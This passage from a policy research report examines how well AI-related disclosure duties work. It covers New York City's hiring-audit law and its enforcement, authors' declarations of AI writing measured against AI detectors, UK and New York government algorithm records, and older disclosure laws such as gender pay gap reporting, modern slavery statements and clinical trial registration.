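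Fixing the phone line would help only people who already know they have something to complain about. Suppose an employer screens 1,000 applicants with an unaudited tool, 5% of them realise that this is illegal, and a tenth of those call 311. That makes five calls. If three-quarters of calls fail to reach DCWP, it hears from about one applicant, and fixing the line raises that to five. Raising awareness from 5% to 20% would produce 20 calls. These rates are invented, and actual awareness may be lower than 5%.

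### One violation or seventeen

DCWP found one violation among the 32 companies. The Comptroller's staff found 17 potential violations among the same companies, involving the quality of the bias audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the posting of results.

One company may account for several of the 17 potential violations, so they involve at most 53% of the companies and possibly far fewer. Some may not be violations, because the city's rules on data are loose enough that two careful reviewers could disagree about whether a particular audit complies.

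But DCWP also hadn't followed its own procedures, so vague rules probably don't explain most of the gap. According to DLA Piper, the agency had a formal "Enforcement Workbook" for these decisions but didn't use it or consult OTI about potential violations. Mayuga had told the council that DCWP was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources to compensate when the law passed. That is a fair complaint about the law's design, but DCWP's limited expertise makes its failure to consult OTI harder to defend.

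The choice of companies is a bigger problem than the disagreement about them. All 32 came from publications by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) that had identified them as having published audits, so they were among the most cooperative employers in the city. The sample left out employers that had published nothing, such as the 253 with open jobs in New York for which the Cornell students found no audit.

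Checking only published audits could discourage employers from publishing, because inspectors could find violations in a flawed audit but would not check an employer that posted nothing. If DCWP pursued the 17 potential violations and no others, it would penalise only employers that had made some attempt to comply.

### DCWP's reply

DCWP responded that it did not believe there was evidence of widespread non-compliance, and that it relied mainly on complaints because its resources were limited.

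The Comptroller's staff hadn't shown that non-compliance was widespread either, since 32 companies with published audits can't represent all the employers that the law covers. But the lack of evidence is not very reassuring, because most test complaints didn't reach DCWP and its own review left out employers that had disclosed nothing. In its reply, DCWP treats the shortage of complaints as a sign that employers are complying, but the law's design and the state of the phone line would have kept complaints low even if they weren't.

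The argument about resources is stronger for some tasks than for others. Looking for audits takes fairly little staff time. The Cornell students made about 620 searches of up to half an hour each, which is at most 310 hours, or about eight weeks' work for one full-time inspector. By comparison, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (March 2026) reported that DCWP had carried out more than 52,000 inspections and 1,230 investigations in the previous year, across all the laws it enforces.

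After the search, DCWP's hardest task is to establish whether the law covers an employer that has no audit. That could take interviews, documents and a demonstration of the software, and DCWP would find that the law doesn't apply to many of these employers. DCWP could reasonably say that it can't do this for hundreds of employers, but it could do it for a few dozen. A random sample of that size would provide the first independent estimate of how many employers without an audit are subject to the law.

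### Whether DCWP can act without a complaint

*Null Compliance* explains DCWP's passivity differently, stating that the law gives the agency no power to investigate on its own initiative. But Timko and Schmidt, citing the Comptroller's review, report that the law allows proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely uses it.

The Comptroller's position is better supported. DCWP had reviewed the 32 companies proactively, not in response to complaints, and it attributed its approach to a lack of resources rather than a lack of authority. It also agreed to monitor whether employers meet the yearly audit requirement, which would make little sense if it had to wait for complaints. *Null Compliance* describes DCWP's behavior accurately but seems to mistake its policy of relying on complaints for a limit set by law.

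It is less clear how much information DCWP can demand from an employer that denies using a covered tool. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's client alert, notes that the commissioner can issue subpoenas. However, the alert mainly discusses the city's consumer protection law, and an employer might contest a subpoena about its hiring software.

### The recommendations DCWP accepted and refused

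The Comptroller's staff made 13 recommendations. DCWP accepted ten in full and one in part, and refused two. Timko and Schmidt list three as declined, but one of those, to follow up on potential violations, is probably the one DCWP partly accepted, because it left open the possibility of following up on some of them. The table groups the main recommendations by subject.

| Recommendation | DCWP's response |
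| --- | --- |
| Explain how to file a complaint, train staff across divisions, and track each complaint to its outcome | Accepted |
| Consult OTI and review bias audits more thoroughly | Accepted |
| Monitor whether employers meet the yearly audit requirement | Accepted |
| Use interviews, demonstrations of tools and system documents in investigations | Accepted |
| Research why there are so few complaints | Refused |
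| Set up a process to find possible violations without complaints | Refused |
| Fully investigate the potential violations that the Comptroller's staff identified | Declined, but DCWP may review some |

Most of the accepted changes would improve how DCWP handles cases it already knows about. The refused changes would have done more to help it find employers that had published nothing and attracted no complaint. Those employers would therefore still have almost no chance of being caught, so the fines would do little to deter them.

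Monitoring the yearly audit requirement is a partial exception. DCWP could start with the organisations that published an audit in 2023 but apparently none in 2024, and ask whether they still use the tool. But this works only for employers that have published at least once.

### Enforcement in 2026

DCWP became much more aggressive during 2026, but mostly about laws other than the hiring law. In January, DLA Piper had suggested that employers might face a "new phase of stringent enforcement". Zohran Mamdani, who became mayor that month, chose Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the FTC, as commissioner. By April, according to Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026), the new priorities included hidden fees, hard-to-cancel subscriptions and the treatment of delivery workers, but not hiring software.

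Levine didn't mention Local Law 144 to the City Council in March. In May testimony with the same title, Levine (2026) described DCWP's recent cases, including $5 million from three delivery apps and $1.5 million from Dunkin' and Taco Bell franchisees, but none were under the hiring law.

DCWP can reach many businesses quickly when it knows which ones to check. In early February, DCWP (2026) announced that it had inspected employment agencies across the city and sent compliance notices to more than 270 of them in a single week, as part of a campaign against illegal fees for job-seekers. It had a list to work from because the agencies were registered. There is no equivalent list of employers that use automated hiring tools, but Local Law 144 also covers employment agencies, so the same approach could work on a smaller scale. A letter asking each registered agency whether it uses such a tool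 would cost little more than the notices DCWP has already sent.

DCWP will also be less able to use a staff shortage as an excuse. Levine said in May that the department would gain 181 posts by the 2029 fiscal year, 77 of them in fiscal 2027. But the first new staff will implement major new laws, so there is no guarantee that any of them will work on a hiring law from 2021.

By the autumn, DCWP was paying more attention to AI. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine appeared at a City Council hearing on AI in October, shortly after giving a speech that emphasised enforcing existing laws. In November, WilmerHale listed algorithmic decision-making among Levine's early interests and advised companies to inventory their hiring tools. Local Law 144 would be an obvious law to use, but neither account mentions a case under it.

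Fines under the law are still hard to find. The Comptroller's staff said that enforcement actions up to June 2025 were rare, that the records contained little detail, and that nobody followed up to check whether employers had fixed the problem. DCWP's main public accounts of its work in 2026 include no fine under Local Law 144. It may have settled a case without announcing it, but it publicised its other victories so readily that an unannounced fine seems unlikely.

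### Attempts to change the law

The city's definition of a covered tool has also stayed the same. In August 2026, DCWP's official page on the law, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, listed no amendment to the 2023 rule. The page explained which violations people could report, linked to the online complaint form, and still said that enforcement "will begin" in July 2023.

The City Council passed one measure about these tools in December 2025, and it became law in January 2026 without the mayor's signature. New York City Council's *A Local Law To conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) requires the city's technology department to study how such tools affect the city's own employees. An earlier version, which Mayuga discussed in the June 2025 testimony, would have put DCWP on a task force about AI and the civil service. The final law doesn't change what private employers must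 disclose.

Two broader city bills could change how DCWP and the public challenge companies. In October, *Mayor Mamdani to Introduce POWER Act* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) announced a bill that would let New Yorkers sue over unfair business practices. In November, council members introduced the UNCAP Act, which would let DCWP challenge "unconscionable" treatment of consumers without first going through a lengthy rule-making process. Neither bill is aimed at bias audits, and job applicants aren't obviously consumers, so the bills may do nothing for Local Law 144 even if they pass.

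The most direct attempt at reform came from the state legislature, where two bills would have closed the loophole for human involvement. Fisher Phillips reported in March 2024 that the bills would also have given applicants a right to sue employers, developers and vendors, so applicants could have acted without waiting for DCWP. Neither bill appears to have become law. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026), an August review of new state and local rules, discusses statutes in Illinois and Connecticut but none from New York State.

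Connecticut's law borrows from New York City's but doesn't require a bias audit. From October 2027, employers in Connecticut will instead have to tell applicants the trade name and purpose of any tool whose output is a "substantial factor" in an employment decision, along with the kinds and sources of personal data it uses. Applicants will then be able to tell an investigator which tool the employer used. New York City asks complainants for this information but doesn't require employers to disclose it.

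## Other duties to disclose the use or making of AI

New York City's hiring law has small fines, a narrow scope and an agency that mostly waits for complaints, so its poor results could be specific to that law. Other disclosure mandates offer a way to check. Scientific journals ask authors to declare whether AI helped write a paper, governments ask their own departments to list the algorithms they use, and New York State asks companies whether automation contributed to their layoffs.

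The journals provide the best evidence, because researchers can look for signs of AI in the papers themselves, even when a paper has no declaration. Prose written with a language model's help tends to differ measurably from other prose. By contrast, when an employer's website has no bias audit, researchers can't tell from the site whether the employer uses a hiring tool.

### Authors' declarations of AI use

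Most leading journals let authors write with AI as long as they declare it. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, collected the policies of 5,114 journals in January 2025. Of these, 3,556 required disclosure, 27 banned AI, two allowed it without disclosure, and 1,529 had no policy the researchers could identify. By October, nearly 800 more journals required disclosure. Authors decide for themselves whether they have anything to declare. Declarations usually go in the methods section or the acknowledgements, though a few journals use the submission form or the cover letter.

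He and Bu searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since the start of 2023 and found 76 that declared AI help with the writing, or about 0.1%. The rate rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later.

The researchers estimated the amount of AI writing from the adjectives in abstracts. Language models use some adjectives more often than people do, so the researchers could work out which mixture of human and AI text best explained the adjectives in a large set of abstracts. The estimated share of AI text in early 2025 was roughly 17%, about 40 times the share of papers that declared AI use.

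He and Bu describe this as one declaration for every 40 papers that show evidence of AI use. Their method estimates the share of text that AI wrote, not the share of papers that used AI. If AI wrote only part of each abstract where it was used, more than 40 papers used AI for every one that declared it. On the other hand, the search couldn't find declarations that authors made only on a submission form, and some of the papers appeared in journals with no disclosure rule.

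The paper's title refers to another finding, that AI writing grew as fast in journals with AI policies as in those without. This is a weak test of disclosure rules, since most of them never aimed to reduce AI use. The declarations are better evidence. Two-thirds of them came from journals with a policy, but about 70% of all the journals had one, so there is little sign that a policy made authors more likely to declare. This is suggestive at best, because there were only 76 declarations and no dates for when each journal adopted its policy.

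### How far detector errors could shift the result

A detector can flag human writing as AI (a false alarm) or fail to notice AI writing (a miss). False alarms make authors look less honest than they are, because some of the flagged papers had no AI use to declare. Misses hide undeclared AI use and can make authors look more honest than they are.

*LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) tested the kind of estimator that He and Bu used on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, when the right answer should have been close to zero. The estimator attributed 13.1% of review papers and 1.9% of other papers to AI. A standard correction adjusts for such errors:

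true share = (measured share − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

The catch rate is the share of AI text that the detector recognises. Applying the correction to the estimate of about 17% gives a wide range of results:

| False-alarm rate | Catch rate | Corrected share of AI text | Ratio to declarations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 100% | 17% | 40 to 1 |
| 1.9% | 100% | 16% | 36 to 1 |
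| 13.1% | 100% | 5% | 11 to 1 |
| 1.9% | 50% | 32% | 74 to 1 |
| 13.1% | 50% | 11% | 26 to 1 |

The 50% catch rate is an assumption, and the false-alarm rates come from a different set of papers. But even the lowest estimate in the table is about ten undeclared uses for each declared one.

Saad and Ting (2026), in *More than half of recent astronomy papers are written with language-model assistance*, found an even larger gap. They counted how often 38 words that language models overuse, such as "delve" and "underscore", appeared in 207,111 papers. They used papers from before 2020 to measure how often astronomers used these words unaided, and 392 papers that declared AI use to measure how often the words appear in AI-assisted prose.

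A simplified calculation shows how this gives an estimate. Suppose AI-assisted papers use the words at 3.6 times the old rate, and the average for all papers in 2025 is 2.6 times the old rate. The share of AI-assisted papers is then

(2.6 − 1) ÷ (3.6 − 1) = 0.62

Saad and Ting's full model also accounts for the fact that these words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Under that model, an estimated 54% of papers in 2025 had a trace of AI. That year, 0.81% of papers contained a declaration, or about one for every 66 papers with a trace of AI.

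Their estimate depends on how often astronomers would have used these words if language models had never existed, which nobody can observe. Under different assumptions, the estimate ranges from 36% to about 80%, so the ratio could be between 44 to one and 99 to one. The estimate depends most on the assumption that authors who declare AI use rely on it as heavily as those who don't. If the declared papers contain twice as many of these words, the estimate rises by 22 percentage points.

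Saad and Ting also show that an earlier, cruder method can fail badly. It checks only whether a paper contains a given word. On these papers it estimated AI use at 47%, but it gave 51% when they applied it to words such as "galaxy" and "redshift", which there is no reason to expect language models to favour. The papers had grown longer, so any given word was more likely to appear at least once.

Commercial detectors assess one document at a time, so researchers can compare each paper's result with its declaration. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran one on 7,251 articles that the journal JAMA Network Open published between January 2022 and March 2025. It flagged 195, of which six (3.1%) declared AI help. Another nine articles declared AI help but weren't flagged, so the detector caught only 40% of the articles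 known to have used AI. Some of those nine may have used AI too lightly to reach the detector's threshold of 10% AI text.

A low catch rate doesn't necessarily distort the 3.1%. If the detector catches 40% of both declared and undeclared AI-assisted articles, about 488 articles used AI, and the 15 declarations are still 3.1% of them. False alarms matter more. Before generative AI became popular, the detector flagged between 0% and 2.2% of articles each month. If 1% of all the articles were false alarms, the share of AI users who declared it would rise to about 5%. At 2.2%, it would be 17%. All these figures are rough because only six of the flagged articles declared AI use.

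Authors submitting to the cancer journals of the American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) disclosed AI use at a much higher rate than one in 40. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* (Evanko and Di Natale) found AI text in 23% of the 11,959 abstracts submitted in 2024. False alarms can explain very little of this, because the detector had flagged only 0.22% of abstracts from before ChatGPT. At that rate, about 26 of the 2,749 flagged abstracts would be errors. The publisher required authors to disclose their AI use, but fewer than 25% did, according to a *Nature* report quoted in *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025).

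The AACR used Pangram's detector, which rarely flags human writing but can miss much AI-written text. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) tested the detector on abstracts published before ChatGPT and on rewrites of them by 23 language models. Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 original abstracts. It missed 6.5% of the rewrites by OpenAI's GPT-5, but 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a newer model from Meta. In the health sciences, it missed 45% on average. If it had missed the same share in the cancer journals, the true share of AI-assisted abstracts in 2024 would have been about 42% instead of 23%. That estimate is only a rough indication, because the journals' authors used older models and the AACR used an older version of the detector.

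These misses also make trends hard to interpret. If authors switch to a model that the detector doesn't recognise, the flagged share falls and they appear more honest, even if nobody has changed what they declare. Estimates also depend on which detector is used. *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (2026) lists a case in which two detectors gave estimates of 7% and 4% for AI use in the same set of 2023 abstracts.

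### Using AI and having to declare it

Detectors provide an outside estimate of how many people use AI, which New York's researchers never had, but they don't show how many of those people had a duty to disclose it. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, points out that many journals require disclosure when AI helps to "create, review, revise, or edit" a manuscript but not when it checks grammar or spelling. Asking a chatbot to fix the English in a clumsy paragraph could count as either editing or checking grammar.

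He and Bu acknowledge that their method can't distinguish polishing from writing, so much of the undeclared use may be exempt. Almost all the declarations that Saad and Ting read concerned grammar, clarity or language editing, so the authors who declared AI use were often reporting help that some journals don't require them to disclose. This is a milder form of null compliance, in which outsiders know roughly how many authors use AI but not how many of them broke a rule.

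Authors also have reasons not to disclose AI use. Matsubara suggests they may fear that declaring it will lower a polished manuscript's score. This fear has some basis, since Evanko and Di Natale found that editors were substantially more likely to reject a manuscript before peer review if it contained AI text. The editors may have been reacting to weak manuscripts rather than to AI, but authors can't be sure of that.

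Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville, told Bradford for *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use* that he would describe a failure to disclose as "a lie", and compared it to hiding a conflict of interest. He also thinks publishers should stop exempting "light editing", because nobody can say where it ends. A rule that covered all AI help would make it clearer when a failure to disclose is a violation, but it would also produce many declarations about spelling, which few readers want. Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) surveyed 109 computer scientists for *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*. Respondents thought that editing for readability rarely needed disclosure, while generating synthetic data usually did.

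### Where authors declare more

How often authors declare AI use seems to depend heavily on how the publisher asks. Since 2023, the JAMA Network has required authors to answer a question about AI when they submit a manuscript. *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI* (Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues) reports that authors declared AI use in 2.7% of 82,829 manuscripts. The rate rose from 1.6% in September 2023 to 4.2% in May 2025. The BMJ Group made disclosure compulsory for submissions in April 2024. *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions* (AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues) found a rate of 5.7% over the following months.

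| Where authors declare AI use | Share that declare it |
| --- | --- |
| Text of JAMA Network Open articles, 2022 to March 2025 (Wolfrath and colleagues) | 0.2% |
| Text of papers in leading journals, early 2025 (He and Bu) | 0.43% |
| Text of astronomy papers, 2025 (Saad and Ting) | 0.81% |
| Submissions to 13 JAMA Network journals, 2023 to 2025 (Perlis and colleagues) | 2.7% |
| Submissions to 49 BMJ Group journals, 2024 (AlFayyad and colleagues) | 5.7% |
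| Papers at EMNLP 2025, an AI conference (Mohapatra and Pruthi) | 40% |
| Submissions to ICLR 2026, an AI conference (Mohapatra and Pruthi) | 64% |

At JAMA Network Open, authors declared AI use in 4.1% of submitted manuscripts, but only 0.2% of published articles mention AI help with the writing. Part of the gap arises because the two figures cover different periods and the submission question also covers uses such as data analysis. But even if all 15 published mentions came from the second half of the articles, the rate for that half would be only about 0.4%. Authors seem more willing to tick a box for editors than to publish a statement for readers, though some may just forget to write one.

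Disclosure rates were much higher at the AI conferences. EMNLP, a conference on language processing, let authors disclose AI use in the paper or in a checklist. ICLR, a conference on machine learning, encouraged authors to include a separate section on AI use. Both gave authors a prompt and an obvious place to answer. These authors also build or study AI tools for a living, so admitting to using one probably does them little harm. Some of the gap is also due to timing, since AI writing spread quickly. Saad and Ting estimate that it went from 20% of astronomy papers in 2024 to 54% in 2025.

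In November 2025, after authors had submitted their papers, ICLR (2025) announced that it would reject papers that made extensive use of AI without disclosing it. The announcement came too late to affect the 64%, but authors already knew about the policy requiring disclosure. For 2027, ICLR has made the disclosure section mandatory and supplies sample wording.

ICLR's problem may not have been a lack of sample wording. Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same statement, word for word, in 95 unrelated submissions, and Pangram's detector flagged the statement as AI-written. Of the ICLR disclosures, 96.5% mentioned editing the paper, but only 2.1% mentioned generating synthetic data. Editing is probably far more common, so this doesn't prove that authors were hiding more serious uses. But it does mean that disclosures can be common and still contain very little information.

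The NeurIPS conference went furthest in checking. For its 2026 position paper track, it allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar changes, and required authors to state how they had used it. The organisers then ran every submission through the AI detector Pangram. *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track* (NeurIPS, 2026) reports that they rejected 178 papers (18.4%) and, for another 123, asked authors to prove that their AI use was within the rules. For 22 of the rejected papers, Pangram had flagged at least half of the text and the authors had denied using AI or declared nothing.

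The published figures also allow a rough estimate of how many authors admitted to using AI at all. The detector flagged at least half the text of about 605 papers, and the organisers rejected or queried 301 of these. Under their rules, they would have rejected any of the others that declared no AI use, so the remaining 300 or so presumably declared some. That means at least half of the heavily flagged papers came with a declaration, though many of their authors may have admitted only to copy-editing when AI had done more.

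The organisers used only ten text samples to test the detector on permitted and forbidden uses, which is weak evidence for rejecting papers. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) found that when AI had only polished a human-written review, Pangram classed it as fully AI-generated about 3% of the time. A whole paper contains many passages of that length, and independent errors would be very unlikely to affect more than half of them. But the errors may not be independent, because an author whose style resembles a chatbot's in one passage may write that way throughout.

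Rules without visible checks seem to have a weaker effect. In late 2023, the AACR's journals banned reviewers from using AI. Flagged reviews fell from 46 to 34 in that quarter, then began rising again.

### The United Kingdom's records of government algorithms

The clearest rise in disclosure outside publishing followed the British government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, introduced in November 2021. The standard is a template on which public bodies describe what an algorithmic tool does and how they use it. It was voluntary at first, and by early 2024 there were about six records. The government then made it mandatory. The UK Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 53 new records over the next 12 months, bringing the total to 59. By the spring of 2026 there were 125, according to the OECD's *Designing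 transparency for government AI*.

The duty applies to all government departments, and to other national public bodies that deliver services or deal directly with the public. It covers tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public. "Significantly" is as vague as New York's "substantially", but a department can't avoid the duty just by giving another criterion more weight than the tool. All the records go on one government website, so readers don't have to search department by department.

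The British government enforces the duty through its control of budgets, not through law or fines. In Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026), a record of ministers' answers, the technology minister Ian Murray explained that a team receives money for a covered tool only after committing to publish a record. The ACLU researchers similarly proposed that New York employers register an audit before using a tool. But a British team can promise a record and then delay it, and a tool that needs no new money may never reach the budget check.

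Other things changed besides money. A central team worked with departments' chief data officers to find tools and complete the records. An official involved acknowledged to the Open Government Partnership, which promotes government transparency, that a mandate alone doesn't produce immediate action, because departments have to sift through large amounts of data. The government also promised to publish a record by the end of 2025 for every covered tool that its departments had identified by March. The OECD reports that it kept that promise.

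That success is hard to interpret because the departments themselves identified the tools. Murray told Parliament that no single mechanism counts every AI tool in use across government. If departments had identified only 100 of 200 covered tools, they could have met the target and left the other 100 unrecorded. Disclosure rose a great deal, but the number of records doesn't show how complete it was.

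A mandate for government bodies doesn't guarantee useful disclosure either. Since February 2025, Australia has required its national agencies to publish statements about their AI use. A year later, a study led by University of Sydney researchers found that many of the statements were hard to find or uninformative (ADM+S, *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds*, 2026). New York's employers had put their audits in similarly obscure places.

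### New York City's reports on its own algorithms

Under Local Law 35, New York City agencies report the algorithmic tools they use, and the city publishes the results once a year. Each agency decides what to report. The State Comptroller, whose staff also reviewed Local Law 144, examined the city's oversight of AI in 2023 and published a follow-up in August 2026.

City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* reports that the follow-up found the city still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and had only partly carried out the 2023 recommendations. The city's technology office replied that its March report had listed a record number of tools. Both can be true, because the number listed also rises when agencies use more AI.

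The Comptroller can criticise agencies but can't make them follow recommendations. The City Council has tried to add a permanent check by creating an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which will analyse agencies' tools and set up a process for public complaints. The office was due by June 2026. By August the city had budgeted for six posts but hadn't announced any work by it.

### Layoffs and the automation question

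New York State has a disclosure duty for which it knows who must respond and receives almost every answer, yet the answers have revealed nothing about AI. Employers with at least 50 full-time workers must warn the state before a large layoff. SHRM's *NY Proposes AI Layoff Disclosure Rule Under WARN Act* explains that this generally means a layoff affecting 250 people, or at least 25 if they make up a third of the workers at a site. Since March 2025, the notice form has included a compulsory question on whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. An employer that answers yes must name the technology.

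In roughly the first year, more than 160 companies filed notices and none answered yes, according to the National Law Review. If automation had contributed to layoffs at 5% of these companies and all of them had answered accurately, the chance of 160 negative answers would be 0.95¹⁶⁰, or about one in 3,700. At 1%, it would be about one in five. So either automation contributed to very few of these layoffs, or some companies answered inaccurately.

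Answers on the form can't show which of these possibilities is true. A company that replaces a team with software can usually point to a fall in sales or a reorganisation as well, and it decides for itself whether automation "contributed". Answering yes would attract news coverage and angry questions from staff, and outsiders couldn't challenge a no without access to the company's internal discussions. Many effects of AI would never appear on the form anyway, because an employer that stops hiring or doesn't replace people who leave has no mass layoff to report.

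### Patterns across the duties

| Duty | Who decides if there is something to disclose | Where it goes | What backs it up | Latest measurement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Local Law 144 | Employer | Employer's website | Fines, mostly after complaints | Audits from 5% of 391 employers |
| Journals' AI rules | Author | The paper or a submission form | Editors, some with detectors | From about 1 in 66 AI-assisted papers to nearly 1 in 4 |
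| AI conferences' rules | Author | A set section or checklist | Possible rejection | 40% to 64% of papers |
| UK algorithm records | Public body | One government website | Control of funding | 125 records, up from about six |
| New York City agencies' reports | Agency | The city's yearly report | State audits | Inventory still incomplete |
| New York State layoff notices | Employer | State form | Compulsory question | No "yes" from over 160 companies |

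Under every one of these duties, those who must disclose also decide what the duty covers. Even the British government, which controls its departments' budgets, relies on them to say which tools they have. Nearly all the duties also have unclear thresholds, set by words such as "substantially", "significantly", "contributed" and "edit". As a result, researchers can usually count disclosures but can't say what share of the required disclosures they represent. AI detectors come closest to measuring that share, but they measure whether AI was used, not whether its use had to be declared.

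Low disclosure is common but not universal, and small fines don't explain where it occurs. Britain has no fines, yet its records multiplied once departments needed them to get funding and had staff to help write them. A lack of central filing doesn't explain low disclosure either, because New York's layoff notices all go to one state agency and still reveal nothing about automation.

The results fit better with the idea that people and organisations disclose less when they have more to lose from an honest answer. An AI researcher loses little by admitting that a chatbot polished a paper, and a British department may lose funding if it refuses to publish a record. An employer with a biased tool, or a company that has replaced its staff with software, has much more to lose by disclosing than by staying silent. The evidence is only a comparison of a few very different duties, and no one has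 tested the idea by changing what disclosers have to lose while holding everything else fixed. Still, the comparison suggests that New York City's result is typical of duties that ask private organisations to publish something that could be used against them.

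## Older disclosure laws and an experiment on auditors

Governments required companies to disclose pay, prices, medical results and pollution long before they asked about AI. In some cases, the penalties or the auditors changed while researchers were measuring how companies responded. These older laws also make it easier to distinguish how many firms file from how many file accurately, which is hard to do in New York because few employers there publish anything.

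### Pay gaps and modern slavery in the United Kingdom

Every year, employers in Great Britain with at least 250 employees must publish the gap between men's and women's pay. They count their staff on a fixed date, 5 April for private employers (Lewis Silkin, *Gender pay gap reporting complete guide*, 2026), and have a year to report. The figures go on a government website that anyone can search.

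The UK's Modern Slavery Act requires companies with a turnover of £36 million or more to publish a yearly statement about what they are doing to keep slavery out of their business and supply chains. University of Nottingham's *Agriculture and Modern Slavery Act Reporting* explains that the board must approve the statement, a director must sign it, and the company's homepage must link to it. However, a company may state that it has taken no steps, and Board Agenda's *Slow start Modern Slavery Act* (2016) notes that the law set no penalties for non-compliance.

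| | Gender pay gap | Modern slavery |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scope test | 250 or more employees | Turnover of £36 million or more |
| Content | Figures calculated by a set formula | A written statement |
| Place of filing | One government website | The company's own website |
| Share that files | More than 95% on time | Roughly 60% to 90%, depending on the companies studied |

According to HRreview's *Gender pay gap ‘largely unchanged’ as most UK employers report disparities*, 10,650 of the about 11,000 employers required to report their gender pay gap did so by the 2025 deadline. The share reporting late was 14% in 2020–21, during the pandemic, and 9% in 2023–24.

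Employers did this without any fines. The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), which enforces the duty, can ask a court for an unlimited fine, according to WiredGov's *Update on gender pay gap reporting for 2024-25*. But the law firm Lewis Silkin obtained figures for *Gender pay gap reporting enforcement* (2026) showing that the EHRC sent 652 warning notices in 2023, 609 in 2024 and 625 in 2025, and imposed no fines. The EHRC also reported that only ten organisations failed to report on time for 2024–25. That is hard to reconcile with 625 warnings unless the ten were the employers that still hadn't reported after a warning. If so, about 98% of the warned employers either reported or showed that they didn't have to.

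The EHRC's claim of full compliance for the previous year should be read with the same care. EHRC (2024) stated that six organisations had missed the deadline and that all six had since reported "or declared themselves out of scope". An employer that declares itself out of scope is removed from the denominator, which moves the compliance rate towards 100%, as a late report does. So employers under this law also judge whether it applies to them, but that depends on headcount, which is much easier to check than the weight a recruiter gives to a software score.

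The 95% is a filing rate, and there seems to be no comparable estimate of how many of the figures are right. Employers calculate their own figures, the law requires no outside audit, and the warning notices were for failing to report.

Of the 10,650 employers that reported on time, 8,294 (78%) disclosed a pay gap in favour of men. This counts somewhat against the idea that organisations stay silent whenever an honest answer could hurt them. A pay gap is less risky to disclose than a low impact ratio, though, because it can arise from having more men in senior jobs and isn't in itself evidence that the employer broke the law.

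Companies have treated the slavery law more casually. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *UK Modern Slavery Act* drew on more than 16,000 statements over five years and reported that 40% of companies persistently failed to comply. The government had not obtained an injunction against any of them. Large companies file more often. *Modern Slavery Reporting Practices in the UK* (2022), a study by the Financial Reporting Council and Lancaster University, examined 100 major companies. Personnel Today reports that one in ten had no statement and that only a third of the statements, or about 30, were clear and easy to read.

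In the early years of the UK's anti-slavery law, just 20% of published statements met all three minimum legal requirements, according to Just Style's *UK companies failing to comply with anti slavery law*. These requirements cover only form, so a false statement could meet them. The law also lets a company comply by writing that it has done nothing, which makes an accuracy rate hard even to define.

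The prescribed figures, the single website and the yearly round of warnings are the more likely reasons for the difference between the two laws. The clarity of the scope test and the use of fines don't explain it, because both laws have a numerical threshold and neither has produced a fine. For years the only public collection of slavery statements belonged to a nonprofit, the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The government later opened its own registry, and *The United Kingdom Modern Slavery Act* (Carle and Brewer, 2023) analysed more than 30,000 entries from 2020 to 2022. But the Independent Anti-Slavery Commissioner's *Dame Sara Thornton publishes IASC study* still called for a "concerted push" to get businesses to use the registry properly. The two laws differ in all these respects at once and cover different companies, so the comparison can't show which difference matters most.

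### Clinical trials and a registry of what is missing

American law on clinical trials comes closest to giving outsiders a list of everything that should produce a disclosure. The FDA Amendments Act of 2007 requires sponsors of certain trials to register them within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. Sponsors must also post summary results within 12 months of the trial's primary completion date, as *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* sets out. Registrations and results both go on ClinicalTrials.gov, so a researcher can list the finished trials without posted results.

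But a missing result isn't always a violation. ClinicalTrials.gov held more than 500,000 studies by July 2024, and *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* reports that most of them, including early drug trials and studies of behavioural treatments, fall outside the law.

*Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that in October 2020, 1,468 of the universities' trials that had finished more than 395 days earlier, about 90%, still had no results on the site. Only four of those without results broke the American law, according to the tracking tool the researchers used.

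Even the figure of four was uncertain. The tool applied the law only to trials from after 2017, but a federal court had ruled in February 2020 that the law also covered trials from 2007 to 2017. The researchers therefore thought they had grossly underestimated the violations.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines, also could not enforce the duty until a 2016 rule allowed it to issue fines, according to *Assessing compliance to reporting mandates in glioblastoma-related clinical trials*. *FDAAA legislation is working, but methodological flaws undermine the reliability*, a study from before that rule, found results on the site for 73 of 243 trials, or 30%. Many of the 243 had no legal duty to report, some because they had finished before the law existed, so the 30% isn't a compliance rate either.

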